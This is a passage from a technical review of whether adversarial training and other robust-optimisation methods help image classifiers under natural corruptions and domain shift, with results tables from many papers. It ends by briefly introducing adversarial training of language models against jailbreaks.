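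The adversarially trained network was the most accurate under corruption on four of the five sets. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays. Even a network trained only on non-robust features, which an attacker can easily reverse, did well on its corrupted images, so such features sometimes survive noise and blur. Mouton and colleagues attribute the accuracy that standard networks lost on the other sets to non-robust features. They did not compare adversarial training with data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered images and might have closed much of the gap. They also acknowledge that they tested only artificial corruptions, low resolutions and one type of network.

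Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, got the opposite result on CIFAR-10. They started from a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, that had already learned from ImageNet. Their method finds the weights to which the loss under attack is most sensitive and trains only those, about 3.6% of the total. They compared it with ordinary adversarial training of all the weights, at a budget of 8/255. The shifted images came from CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the common corruptions benchmark. Accuracies are in per cent:

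| Network | Unaltered | Corrupted, all severities | Corrupted, highest severity | Highest severity, also under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 96.3 | 86.8 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| All weights trained | 85.0 | 76.2 | 69.6 | 25.2 |
| Selected weights trained | 82.6 | 74.0 | 68.3 | 27.9 |

Adversarial training lowered this network's accuracy on corrupted images by more than ten percentage points. Most of that drop also appeared on unaltered images, since all three networks lost about a tenth of their accuracy when the images were corrupted. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, adversarial training of all the weights reduced accuracy under corruption from 51.8% to 28.0%, and the share of accuracy lost to corruption rose from 36% to 52%.

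The last column of the table shows results for both kinds of shift combined, which few experiments test. Only the adversarially trained networks kept any accuracy when an attacker altered images that were already damaged. But accidental shift weakened their defence. When Wang and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 test images with CIFAR-10.1, a new set of unmodified photographs, the fully trained network's ordinary accuracy fell from 85.0% to 72.8%, and its accuracy under attack fell from 43.6% to 25.1%. A defence measured on familiar images may therefore be much weaker in use. Wang and colleagues gave no CIFAR-10.1 result for the network without adversarial training, so it is unclear from this test whether such training helps with this natural shift.

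The two experiments differ in budget, network, training method and data, and any of these could explain the disagreement. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) offers a clue. It compared five forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using the same network and a budget of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, the five networks had almost equal accuracy, from 47.3% to 49.2%. On corrupted images they ranged from 69.0% to 76.7%, in the same order as their accuracy on unaltered images. Two networks that both scored 48.2% under attack were seven points apart under corruption. In this small sample, accuracy under corruption had little to do with resistance to attack.

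### Why noise and fog respond differently

Work from 2018 to 2021 had already found that the gain depends on several things, including the type of corruption. Ford and colleagues had found that adversarial training helps with noise and some blur but hurts in fog and low contrast. Two of them looked for the reason with Yin, Lopes and colleagues in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019).

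A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are patterns that change slowly across the image, such as a gradual change in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. If $C(x)$ is the corrupted version of an image $x$, the corruption adds the difference $C(x) - x$. Yin and colleagues measured how much of that difference is fine detail with the ratio

$$\frac{\|H(C(x)-x)\|^2}{\|C(x)-x\|^2},$$

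where $H$ is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. Noise and many kinds of blur change mostly fine detail, while fog and contrast changes are concentrated in the low frequencies. The higher a corruption's ratio, the more adversarial training tended to help.

The researchers tested networks on one frequency at a time by adding a single wave of fixed strength to each image and recording the error rate. The standard CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. The adversarially trained network did far better at high frequencies but worse at the very lowest. In a further test with low-frequency noise, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training had apparently taught the network to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

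A much simpler change had a similar effect. Yin and colleagues trained a network with a filter in front of it that removes fine detail, and compared it with the others on CIFAR-10-C (in per cent):

| Training | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.8 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 77.3 |
| Adversarial | 80.2 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Standard, with filter | 87.7 | 81.9 | 69.2 | 83.0 |

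The filter raised average accuracy more than adversarial training did. Yin and colleagues argue, however, that removing fine detail should not stop an attacker, who can search for errors in the low frequencies instead. When they attacked the adversarially trained network, the successful perturbations were concentrated in those frequencies. A gain under corruption is therefore weak evidence of general robustness, because the network may only have learned to ignore fine detail. Mouton and colleagues did not test a filter or train on blurred images, so the same could be true of the medical networks.

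Whether adversarial training helps on average depends on how the average is calculated. It raised mean accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but worsened mean corruption error from 100 to 108. Mean corruption error divides a network's error rate on each corruption by the standard network's error rate on it, then averages the ratios, scaled so that the standard network scores 100. The adversarially trained network's error rate in fog was 2.7 times the standard network's, which outweighed the halving of errors in glass blur. Neither average suits every purpose, because a developer would want to weight the corruptions by how often they occur in use.

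Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog and trained a network on it, but accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the content of natural images. An uncertainty set therefore needs to do more than match the size and frequency of a real shift if it leaves out the shift's structure.

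They had more success with AutoAugment, a varied set of image transformations that one of them, Ekin Cubuk, had developed with others to improve ordinary accuracy. After they removed the brightness and contrast changes that appear in the benchmark, a model trained with AutoAugment reached 86.1% accuracy on average and 94.6% in fog, with a mean corruption error of 64. A follow-up, *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization* (2020), restricted the range of frequencies a network uses and reported better results than adversarial training in fog, low contrast and one kind of noise.

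### How the budget changes the result

Most early comparisons tested networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, usually with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, asked whether a budget chosen for corruptions would do better. They trained a ResNet-18 at a range of budgets and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy was 74.5% with standard training, 73.8% with a budget of 8/255 and 82.7% with a budget of 1/255.

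With attacks limited by Euclidean length $\varepsilon$, they reported results for each corruption, in per cent:

| Corruption | Standard | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

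The average peaks at 0.1 because larger budgets add little protection against noise while ordinary accuracy keeps falling. But accuracy on fog and contrast falls at every budget above zero, even one so small that it hardly changes the image. Tuning the budget reduces the harm in fog but doesn't remove it. Of these budgets, zero is best for a camera whose main problem is fog.

The best budget, 0.1, is also far smaller than the corruptions, so a worst-case guarantee for that budget does not cover them. The mildest fog in the benchmark moves a CIFAR-10 image by an average Euclidean distance of 2.8, the heaviest fog by 10.2, and even the mildest blur by 0.43. Distance is a poor guide to difficulty anyway, because brightness changes are about as large as fog but reduce accuracy much less.

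Kireev and colleagues also compared adversarial training with training on random noise, which takes less compute. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 has a nearly constant length of about $0.05\sqrt{3072}$, or 2.8, so a training set of only noisy images contains hardly any that are closer to the original. A network trained this way overfitted to that noise level and reached 80.5% accuracy under corruption. Keeping half of each training batch clean and doubling the noise raised accuracy to 85.0%, above the 83.4% for adversarial training. The comparison favours noise training, since the benchmark includes noise. But AugMix, which blends several random transformations of each image, reached 86.6% without training on noise, and 88.6% with an added term that rewards consistent answers. Its accuracy on clean images was 95.0%, about the same as with standard training.

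The benefit almost disappeared on larger photographs. On 100 classes of ImageNet, adversarial training with the best budgets raised accuracy under corruption only from 47.5% to 48.4%, while the full version of AugMix reached 59.3%. The gain also did not carry over to ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The standard network and the adversarially trained ones all scored 33.2% there. These results are evidence against adversarial training as a general remedy for accidental shift, at least in a small network.

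Choosing a budget by its score on the test corruptions can exaggerate the gain, so Kireev and colleagues repeated the choice using four other corruptions. They got the same budgets in all but one case, and in that case the accuracy did not change. But the four new corruptions are of the same general types as the originals, so this does not show that the budgets would suit unfamiliar kinds of shift.

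*Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It argues from theory that adversarial training can improve accuracy on shifted data, applies the idea to pretraining as well, and tests it with a ResNet-34. Training on Euclidean attacks raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 57.8% to 71.0%, and training on attacks limited per pixel raised it to 73.8%. Accuracy on fog again fell, from 67.0% to 51.1% and 41.0% respectively.

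On ImageNet-C, however, Euclidean adversarial training improved accuracy on every corruption. Average accuracy rose from 15.0% to 36.3%, and accuracy in fog rose from 6.2% to 36.5%. But the standard network in this test was unusually weak, labelling only 33.7% of brightened photographs correctly, compared with 69.8% for Yin and colleagues' standard ImageNet network. Differences between the networks and the versions of the corruptions may explain some of that gap, but a gain over such a low baseline is poor evidence that adversarial training solves the problem with fog.

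### Separate statistics for attacked images

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, tried to keep what a network learns from attacks without the loss of ordinary accuracy. They suspected batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals by the mean and variance of the current batch of images. Attacked images have different statistics from clean ones, so a layer that sees both fits neither well. Their method, AdvProp, gives each kind its own normalisation layers, while both share all other weights. Each update has four steps:

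1. Attack a batch of clean images, using the layers reserved for attacked images.
2. Compute the loss on the clean images through the main normalisation layers.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images through the reserved layers.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

After training, the developer discards the reserved layers. Xie and colleagues used budgets of 1 to 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale and tested EfficientNets, a family of networks in eight sizes from B0 to B7. For B7, the largest, the results were:

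| Training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 59.4 | 37.7% |
| Clean and attacked images, shared layers | 85.1% | 56.0 | 40.4% |
| AdvProp | 85.2% | 52.9 | 44.7% |

The middle row shows that the attacked images accounted for roughly half of the gain under corruption, and the separate layers for the rest. The separate layers mattered more in smaller or older networks. Training a ResNet-50 on both kinds of image with shared layers reduced its ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 points.

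The ImageNet-A result is notable because the photographs are real and unmodified. But researchers chose them for being hard to classify, so they are not an ordinary natural shift. The gain also depended on network size, with AdvProp adding 7.0 points on ImageNet-A for the large B7 network but only 0.4 for the small B0. This may be why adversarial training lowered accuracy on such photographs from 5.9% to 5.5% or less for Kireev and colleagues, who used a much smaller network than B7.

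Kireev and colleagues also tested AdvProp on CIFAR-10-C. Its average accuracy, 82.9%, was no better than that of plain adversarial training with a well-chosen budget. It scored 88.2% in fog, almost the same as standard training, while plain adversarial training with Euclidean attacks scored 77.5%. But in Gaussian noise it scored 77.0%, compared with 83.4% for plain adversarial training. Separate layers seem to avoid most of the harm in fog by giving up some of the protection against noise.

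AdvProp takes considerably more computation than ordinary training, because every batch needs its own attacks. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that simply shortening AdvProp's training to use an ordinary amount of computation severely reduced accuracy, and then redesigned the computationally intensive steps.

### Worst cases measured in features

The methods so far limit how much each pixel, or the image as a whole, may change. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, wanted robustness to larger changes, such as new weather or a new city for a self-driving car, using training data from only one setting. Namkoong and Duchi had also worked on the penalised method of Sinha and colleagues, in which an opponent pays a price for moving an image. Volpi and colleagues kept the price but measured the move in the network's last hidden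 layer, whose output $g(x)$ summarises what the network has recognised:

$$\sup_{x'} \Big\{L(\theta, x', y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|_2^2\Big\}.$$

An image's pixels may then change a great deal, for example by gaining colour, with little penalty if the network still represents the image in much the same way. The method alternates between training the network and using this formula to make harder images, which it adds to the training set. The paper shows that when the penalty's weight $\gamma$ is large, the worst case is approximately the ordinary loss plus a term that penalises how steeply the loss changes with the features.

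Because nobody knows in advance how far a new setting will be from the old one, Volpi and colleagues trained several networks, each with a different penalty on the distance between attacked and original images. For each test image, they used the answer of the most confident network. They reported better accuracy on unfamiliar sets of digits and on street scenes in other seasons and weather, which are closer to accidental shift than noise added by software. Measuring distance by the network's features has a weakness that measuring it in pixels does not, because a change in something that matters goes unpenalised if the features miss it.

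Kireev and colleagues later used a related idea for corruptions. Their variant perturbs the signals in several network layers, each within its own limit, without checking that any real image would produce those signals. It needs only one gradient step, and training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, against 9.4 hours for an earlier method based on perceptual distance. It raised accuracy under corruption from 83.4% to 84.1%. It also added one point to the best version of AugMix, for 89.6%, so robust optimisation can still help a little when augmentation has already provided most of the improvement.

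### Whether the tuned networks would stop an attacker

The training budget that works best against corruptions is small by the standards of security. An attacker who can change every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 can move it by a Euclidean distance of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}$, or 1.74, which is 17 times the budget that Kireev and colleagues found best. They report that their tuned networks resisted Euclidean attacks of length 0.05 to 0.5 substantially better than a standard network. But they note that resistance to attack, unlike resistance to corruption, does not extend far beyond the training budget, so their networks would probably stop only an attacker who makes very small changes.

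Training at 8/255 also protects against smaller attacks. In Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues' experiments, a network with ordinary adversarial training kept 76.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, 68.3% at 4/255 and 48.2% at 8/255, so an attacker with the full budget still succeeds on about half of all images. On CIFAR-10, a developer therefore has to choose between a training budget near 1/255, which gives better accuracy under corruption, and one near 8/255, which protects better against attackers but can leave the network less accurate under corruption than standard training would.

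AdvProp offers even less reason for confidence. The finished network uses the normalisation layers that saw only clean images, so training never minimised its loss under attack in the form in which people use it. Xie and colleagues aimed at better recognition and reported no tests against attackers. Volpi and colleagues likewise set out to handle larger shifts than imperceptible attacks, and success at that would not imply resistance to small, carefully chosen changes. (Networks trained directly on corruptions have almost none.)

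The medical networks are the clearest case of one training run helping against both attacks and accidental shift. Mouton and colleagues' adversarially trained networks scored between 57% and 74% under AutoAttack at 4/255, the budget used in training, while the standard networks scored almost zero. The PathMNIST network was more accurate under attack, at 57.5%, than on images corrupted by ordinary noise, blur and compression, at 45.8%, because those corruptions are not limited to the training budget.

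## Experiments that change what the worst case ranges over

In most of the experiments so far, the opponent could change each image only slightly. Robust optimisation does not require that limit, and what it protects against depends on its uncertainty set. Researchers have tried sets made of groups of examples, simulated weather, and several attacks at once. They have mostly tested each set on the kind of shift they designed it for, so there is little direct evidence about protection against both accidental and malicious shift.

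### Groups of training examples

A classifier can fail on a rare kind of example with little effect on its average accuracy. Hu and colleagues had found that letting the opponent reweight whole groups works better than letting it reweight single examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this idea to large neural networks. Their method, group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst group:

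$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so no mixture is worse than the worst single group.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the rough idea as finding the group with the highest loss, training on it and repeating. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm of this kind could be unstable. They instead gave each group a weight $q_g$ and changed the weights gradually. In its simplest form, each update has four steps:

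1. Pick a group $g$ at random, and an example from it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta L)$, where $L$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take an ordinary training step on the example, scaled by $q_g$.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 2 and 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After ten updates for each group, the harder group has $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times the weight of the easier one, so it holds 82% of the total weight. Training takes about as long as standard training because the method doesn't need to search for a worst input.

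The main test was Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network can get all 56 wrong and still be right on 98.8% of the training images. These are the test accuracies of a ResNet-50, in per cent:

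| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Group DRO | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Standard, strong weight penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty and size adjustment | 93.7 | 90.5 |

The first two networks labelled every training image correctly. Once the loss is close to zero on every example, it is close to zero on every group, so the opponent has almost nothing to reweight. The networks still made errors on the rare group because they had memorised its few training images without learning what those images have in common. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that the network had to sort by hair colour, group DRO without extra regularisation gave no improvement, and both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group.

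Sagawa and colleagues therefore increased the usual penalty on large weights ten-thousandfold for Waterbirds, so that the network could no longer fit all the training data. Standard training then had low accuracy on the rare group, while group DRO did better on that group but lost some accuracy on the others. Stopping training early had a similar effect. The size adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. This gives more weight to small groups, where a low training loss is a poorer guide to accuracy on new images.

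Much of the gain comes from knowing the groups. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method separately, sampling all four groups equally often gave 88.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for standard training. But on a language task, judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, equal sampling scored 64.8%, below standard training's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Some groups are harder for reasons other than size, which fixed weights based on size don't account for.

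On the same dataset, Moayeri and colleagues found that networks trained against Euclidean attacks lost more accuracy than standard networks when the background did not match the bird, so two forms of robust optimisation had opposite effects on the same accidental shift.

Sagawa and colleagues' main experiments did not include an attacker. In principle, group DRO offers some protection against an attacker who can only choose which groups the images come from, for example by submitting only waterbirds on land. It offers no guarantee against someone who alters pixels, or who searches within a group for images the network gets wrong.

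Later variants address other weaknesses. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024) points out that a few mislabelled examples can raise the loss of a whole group and stop the network from learning the others. *STaR-DRO* (2026) divides each group's loss by the current average, so that high losses from early in training do not dominate the weights. *CTC-DRO* (2025) applies robust optimisation to speech recognition to reduce differences in accuracy between languages.

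*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) is the variant most relevant to attackers. Before updating the group weights, its algorithm searches for a more damaging version of every training example, using a penalty much like the one Sinha and colleagues used. The opponent can therefore alter inputs as well as change the mix of groups. A set like this could cover both kinds of shift, provided the penalty is weak enough to allow changes as large as the real ones.

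### When the test data come from a new group

Every test image in Waterbirds belongs to a group that the network has seen in training, but a hospital that buys a classifier is usually a new group. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied this harder problem. Its benchmark, DomainBed, uses datasets with several domains, which are sources of data such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each method trains on all the domains but one and is tested on the one left out. The paper compared standard training with eight specialised methods, including group DRO, on seven datasets, which meant training 45,900 networks.

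Standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the new domains, group DRO 65.5% and the best method 67.2%. For these figures, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings using held-out images from the training domains. They also tried two other ways of choosing settings, and no method beat standard training by more than one point under any of the three. Three quarters of group DRO's deficit came from a single dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% against 41.2% for standard training.

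This does not contradict the Waterbirds results. No mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons is a set of sketches, so the test domain lies outside group DRO's uncertainty set and its guarantee does not apply. Standard training also did well partly because the set-up used a larger network than most earlier work, varied data augmentation and careful tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not claim that the other methods can never do better. They doubt whether some of the datasets are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few.

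The choice of settings strongly affected results on Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour helps to predict its label but the relation between colour and label differs between domains. When the settings were chosen using the training domains, every method scored about 52%. Choosing them using images from the test domain raised standard training to 58.5% and invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain, to 70.2%. A developer preparing for an unknown shift has no images from it, so that improvement would be hard to obtain in practice.

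None of the seven datasets in DomainBed contains attacked images, so the benchmark is evidence only about accidental shift. It shows that specialised training can fail to beat a well-tuned standard network even under that kind of shift.

### Changes produced by a learned generator

Fog changes a photograph a great deal, but in a limited number of ways. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, built uncertainty sets from such changes. They use a function $G(x, \delta)$ that takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $\delta$, and returns the same scene under different conditions. Training minimises the loss under the worst conditions:

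$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(\theta, G(x,\delta), y\big)\Big].$$

If $G(x,\delta) = x + \delta$ and $\Delta$ is a small box, this is ordinary adversarial training. If $G$ rotates the image by an angle $\delta$, the opponent looks for the worst rotation.

No such formula exists for snow, so Robey and colleagues train a generative network on two collections of unlabelled images, such as road signs in sunshine and road signs in snow. The collections need not show the same signs. The generator learns to turn images from the first collection into images that resemble the second as a whole, and varying $\delta$ changes the result, for example from a dusting of snow to a blizzard. In one of their examples, the generator changes the brightness of photographs of house numbers, and $\delta$ is two numbers between −1 and 1. The opponent can alter every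 pixel substantially, but only by choosing those two numbers.

A generator can therefore learn the structure of fog from examples. The fog-like noise that Yin and colleagues used in training lacked this structure.

Robey and colleagues report improvements of up to 30 percentage points over the best earlier classifiers on parts of ImageNet-C, including snow, frost, contrast and brightness. Their method also beat domain adaptation, which also uses unlabelled images from the new conditions, so access to those images does not explain the whole gain. Robey and colleagues could combine generators to prepare for two changes at once, and a generator trained on one dataset also worked on others.

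Because the method needs examples, it only covers changes that somebody has foreseen and photographed. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), relaxes this requirement for problems like those in DomainBed. Its generator learns from the differences between the training domains, so the developer needs no images from the test domain. The thesis reports state-of-the-art results on unseen domains in medical imaging, molecular identification and image classification. This suggests that specialised methods can beat standard training, although the evidence comes from the methods' own designer. The approach still depends on the new domain differing from the training domains in roughly the way they differ from each other.

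The results that Robey and colleagues list as their contributions all concern natural variation, and none tests resistance to pixel attacks. The thesis likewise covers small perturbations and distribution shift in separate parts, with different algorithms for each. Nothing in the objective is a reason to expect a network trained on snow to resist pixel attacks, because the snow generator could produce almost none of them.

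### Several attacks at once

An uncertainty set could also be the union of several smaller ones. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that no classifier can resist both attacks in certain pairs. In their model, the label is $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature usually equals the label, and $d$ weak features each have a mean of $\eta$ times the label and a variance of 1.

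Let $d$ be 10,000 and $\eta$ be 0.02. For a positive example, the weak features add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of their sum is right about 98% of the time. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.04 can shift the average sum from 200 to −200, but hardly affects the strong feature. An $\ell_1$ attacker whose changes can total at most 2 across all features can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that resists one attack must use the features that the other destroys. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier's average error under the two attacks is at least 50%, so none does better than always giving the same answer.

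They proved a similar, slightly weaker result for $\ell_\infty$ attacks combined with rotations and shifts of the image. This pair is more relevant here because a badly mounted camera also rotates images. On CIFAR-10, they allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly in every position. A standard network scored 5.9%. A network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 4/255 scored about 9%, compared with 71.0% under the attacks it had trained on. A network trained on rotations and shifts scored 0% under $\ell_\infty$ attack. Training on either kind of change gave almost no protection against the other. But a real camera would not rotate each photograph to its worst angle, so its effect would be milder.

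Tramèr and Boneh then trained on both, using whichever change was worse for each image. This network got 65.7% of images right under both, compared with the 71.0% it would get if there were no trade-off. For $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks together, the figures were 61.1% and 66.2%. Real networks therefore lose some robustness when trained on several attacks, but far less than in the simple model. Training also takes more computation with each added attack.

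An attacker can leave the union by combining different kinds of change. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation with a smaller $\ell_\infty$ change, the accuracy of the network trained on both fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Accidental shifts also combine, as when a tilted camera films in fog, so a list of separate worst cases can be incomplete for both kinds of shift.

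On MNIST, training against a larger set of attacks can also give a false impression of safety. Networks trained on three types of attack learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which resembles the rounding in Mądry and colleagues' network. Below the threshold, the loss does not change, so gradient-based attacks have no gradient to follow. The networks seemed to resist $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, but attacks that do not use gradients reduced accuracy to about 50%.

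Apart from the rotations and shifts, Tramèr and Boneh tested no changes that might occur by accident. They left the relation between multiple attacks and common corruptions for further work.

### Attacks treated as domains

Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, borrowed a method from research on accidental shift and used it against attackers. They treat each attack as a domain, on the grounds that different attacks produce different distributions of images. A classifier that they trained to tell nine attacks apart from the changes to the pixels was right 45.1% of the time, where guessing would give 11%. The borrowed method, risk extrapolation, adds a penalty when the losses on the domains differ:

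$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^m L_a + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_m),$$

where $L_a$ is the average loss under attack $a$, and $\beta$ is usually 10. If the losses are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, their mean is 1.25 and the penalty is 3.1. A network with a loss of 1.4 under every attack has a higher mean but no penalty, so training prefers it. The penalty also falls if a network merely gets worse under the easy attacks, and some of this happened in practice.

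Ibrahim and colleagues compared this with averaging the loss over attacks and with a method from Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Maini and colleagues merge three types of attack into one by taking, at every step, whichever type of step raises the loss most. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent. In the third column, the attacker picks the most damaging of up to nine attacks for each image, some of which the network had not met in training:

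| Training | Unaltered | Worst of all attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $\ell_\infty$ attack | 80.8 | 16.9 | 52.3 |
| Average over attacks | 80.0 | 14.2 | 26.5 |
| Average, losses equalised | 76.8 | 23.5 | 48.2 |
| Merged attack | 78.6 | 16.5 | 42.1 |
| Merged attack, losses equalised | 77.4 | 19.6 | 51.2 |

Equalising the losses helped against attackers. Without it, neither method of training on several attacks beat training on one. On MNIST, equalising raised accuracy under the worst attack from 3.4% to 25.9%, but accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.0% to 90.0%.

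The last column is a rare test of whether training against a wider set of attacks also protects against accidents. Training against the single $\ell_\infty$ attack did best, but something unusual seems to have affected the test. The undefended network scored only 21.8% on the corrupted images, while Kireev and colleagues' standard network of the same type scored 74.5%. Adversarial training also improved accuracy in fog, from 32.5% to 45.8%, although most other experiments on CIFAR-10 found the opposite. These results don't suggest that adding attacks improves accuracy under corruption, but they are too odd to settle the question.

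### One perturbation for each domain

Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, borrowed in the other direction, by adapting adversarial training to accidental shift. For a small budget, adversarial training is roughly standard training plus a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with each image:

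$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big\|.$$

Xin and colleagues instead add the same perturbation to every image in a domain. The penalty then becomes

$$\varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big\|$$

for each domain. The only difference is that the average comes before the length. If two images have gradients $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, the average length is 2.24, but the average gradient is $(1, 0)$, with length 1. What differs between the images cancels, and what they share remains. In photographs of cats on grass, Xin and colleagues argue, the images share the grass, so the perturbation teaches the network to rely on it less.

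The usual version of invariant risk minimisation also penalises an average over each domain, in this case how much the loss would change if the network's output were rescaled. A classifier already best in every domain would gain nothing from rescaling. Xin and colleagues proved that this penalty is the square of a reweighted version of their own, so the two methods are related, but they do not generally give the same network.

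They tested their method beside many others on Colored MNIST and three sets of more realistic images. NICO shows objects in varying contexts, PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals taken in different places. These are accuracies on new domains, in per cent:

| Method | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
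| Standard training | 58.5 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 |
| Group DRO | 61.2 | 71.0 | 80.4 | 36.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.2 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 42.0 |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.3 | 71.5 | 81.8 | 40.7 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 57.9 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 42.6 |
| Sinha and colleagues' method | 57.9 | 68.2 | 80.4 | 26.1 |
| Volpi and colleagues' method | 56.3 | 69.5 | 80.2 | 41.2 |
| One perturbation per domain | 68.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 42.7 |

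The new method never did worse than standard training, which was true of few of the other methods. But its only large gain was on Colored MNIST, where the figures for standard training, group DRO and invariant risk minimisation are those Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained by choosing settings on the test domain. On the other three datasets it gained half a point or less. It scored 72.6% on ImageNet objects with random backgrounds, against 71.9% for standard training, so it removed little of the reliance on backgrounds.

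The results for the older methods bear more directly on whether training against attackers helps with accidental shift. On the three realistic datasets, ordinary adversarial training scored between 1.6 points below and 0.5 points above standard training. Sinha and colleagues' method, which comes with a certificate for small shifts, lost more than 16 points on the animal photographs. Risk extrapolation, which had helped Ibrahim and colleagues against attackers, did no better than standard training on most of these accidental shifts, even though it was designed for them.

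Xin and colleagues' main experiments did not test whether their networks resist attack. There is little reason to expect much resistance, because an attacker can tailor a change to each image, while training exposed the networks only to changes shared by a whole domain.

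## Experiments with language models trained against attacks

A language model responds to a prompt by writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. An image classifier should keep the same label when an attacker changes the image slightly. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a language model's output should be harmless whatever the prompt. A jailbreak can therefore look nothing like the original request, and small changes to the training prompts will not produce every dangerous prompt.

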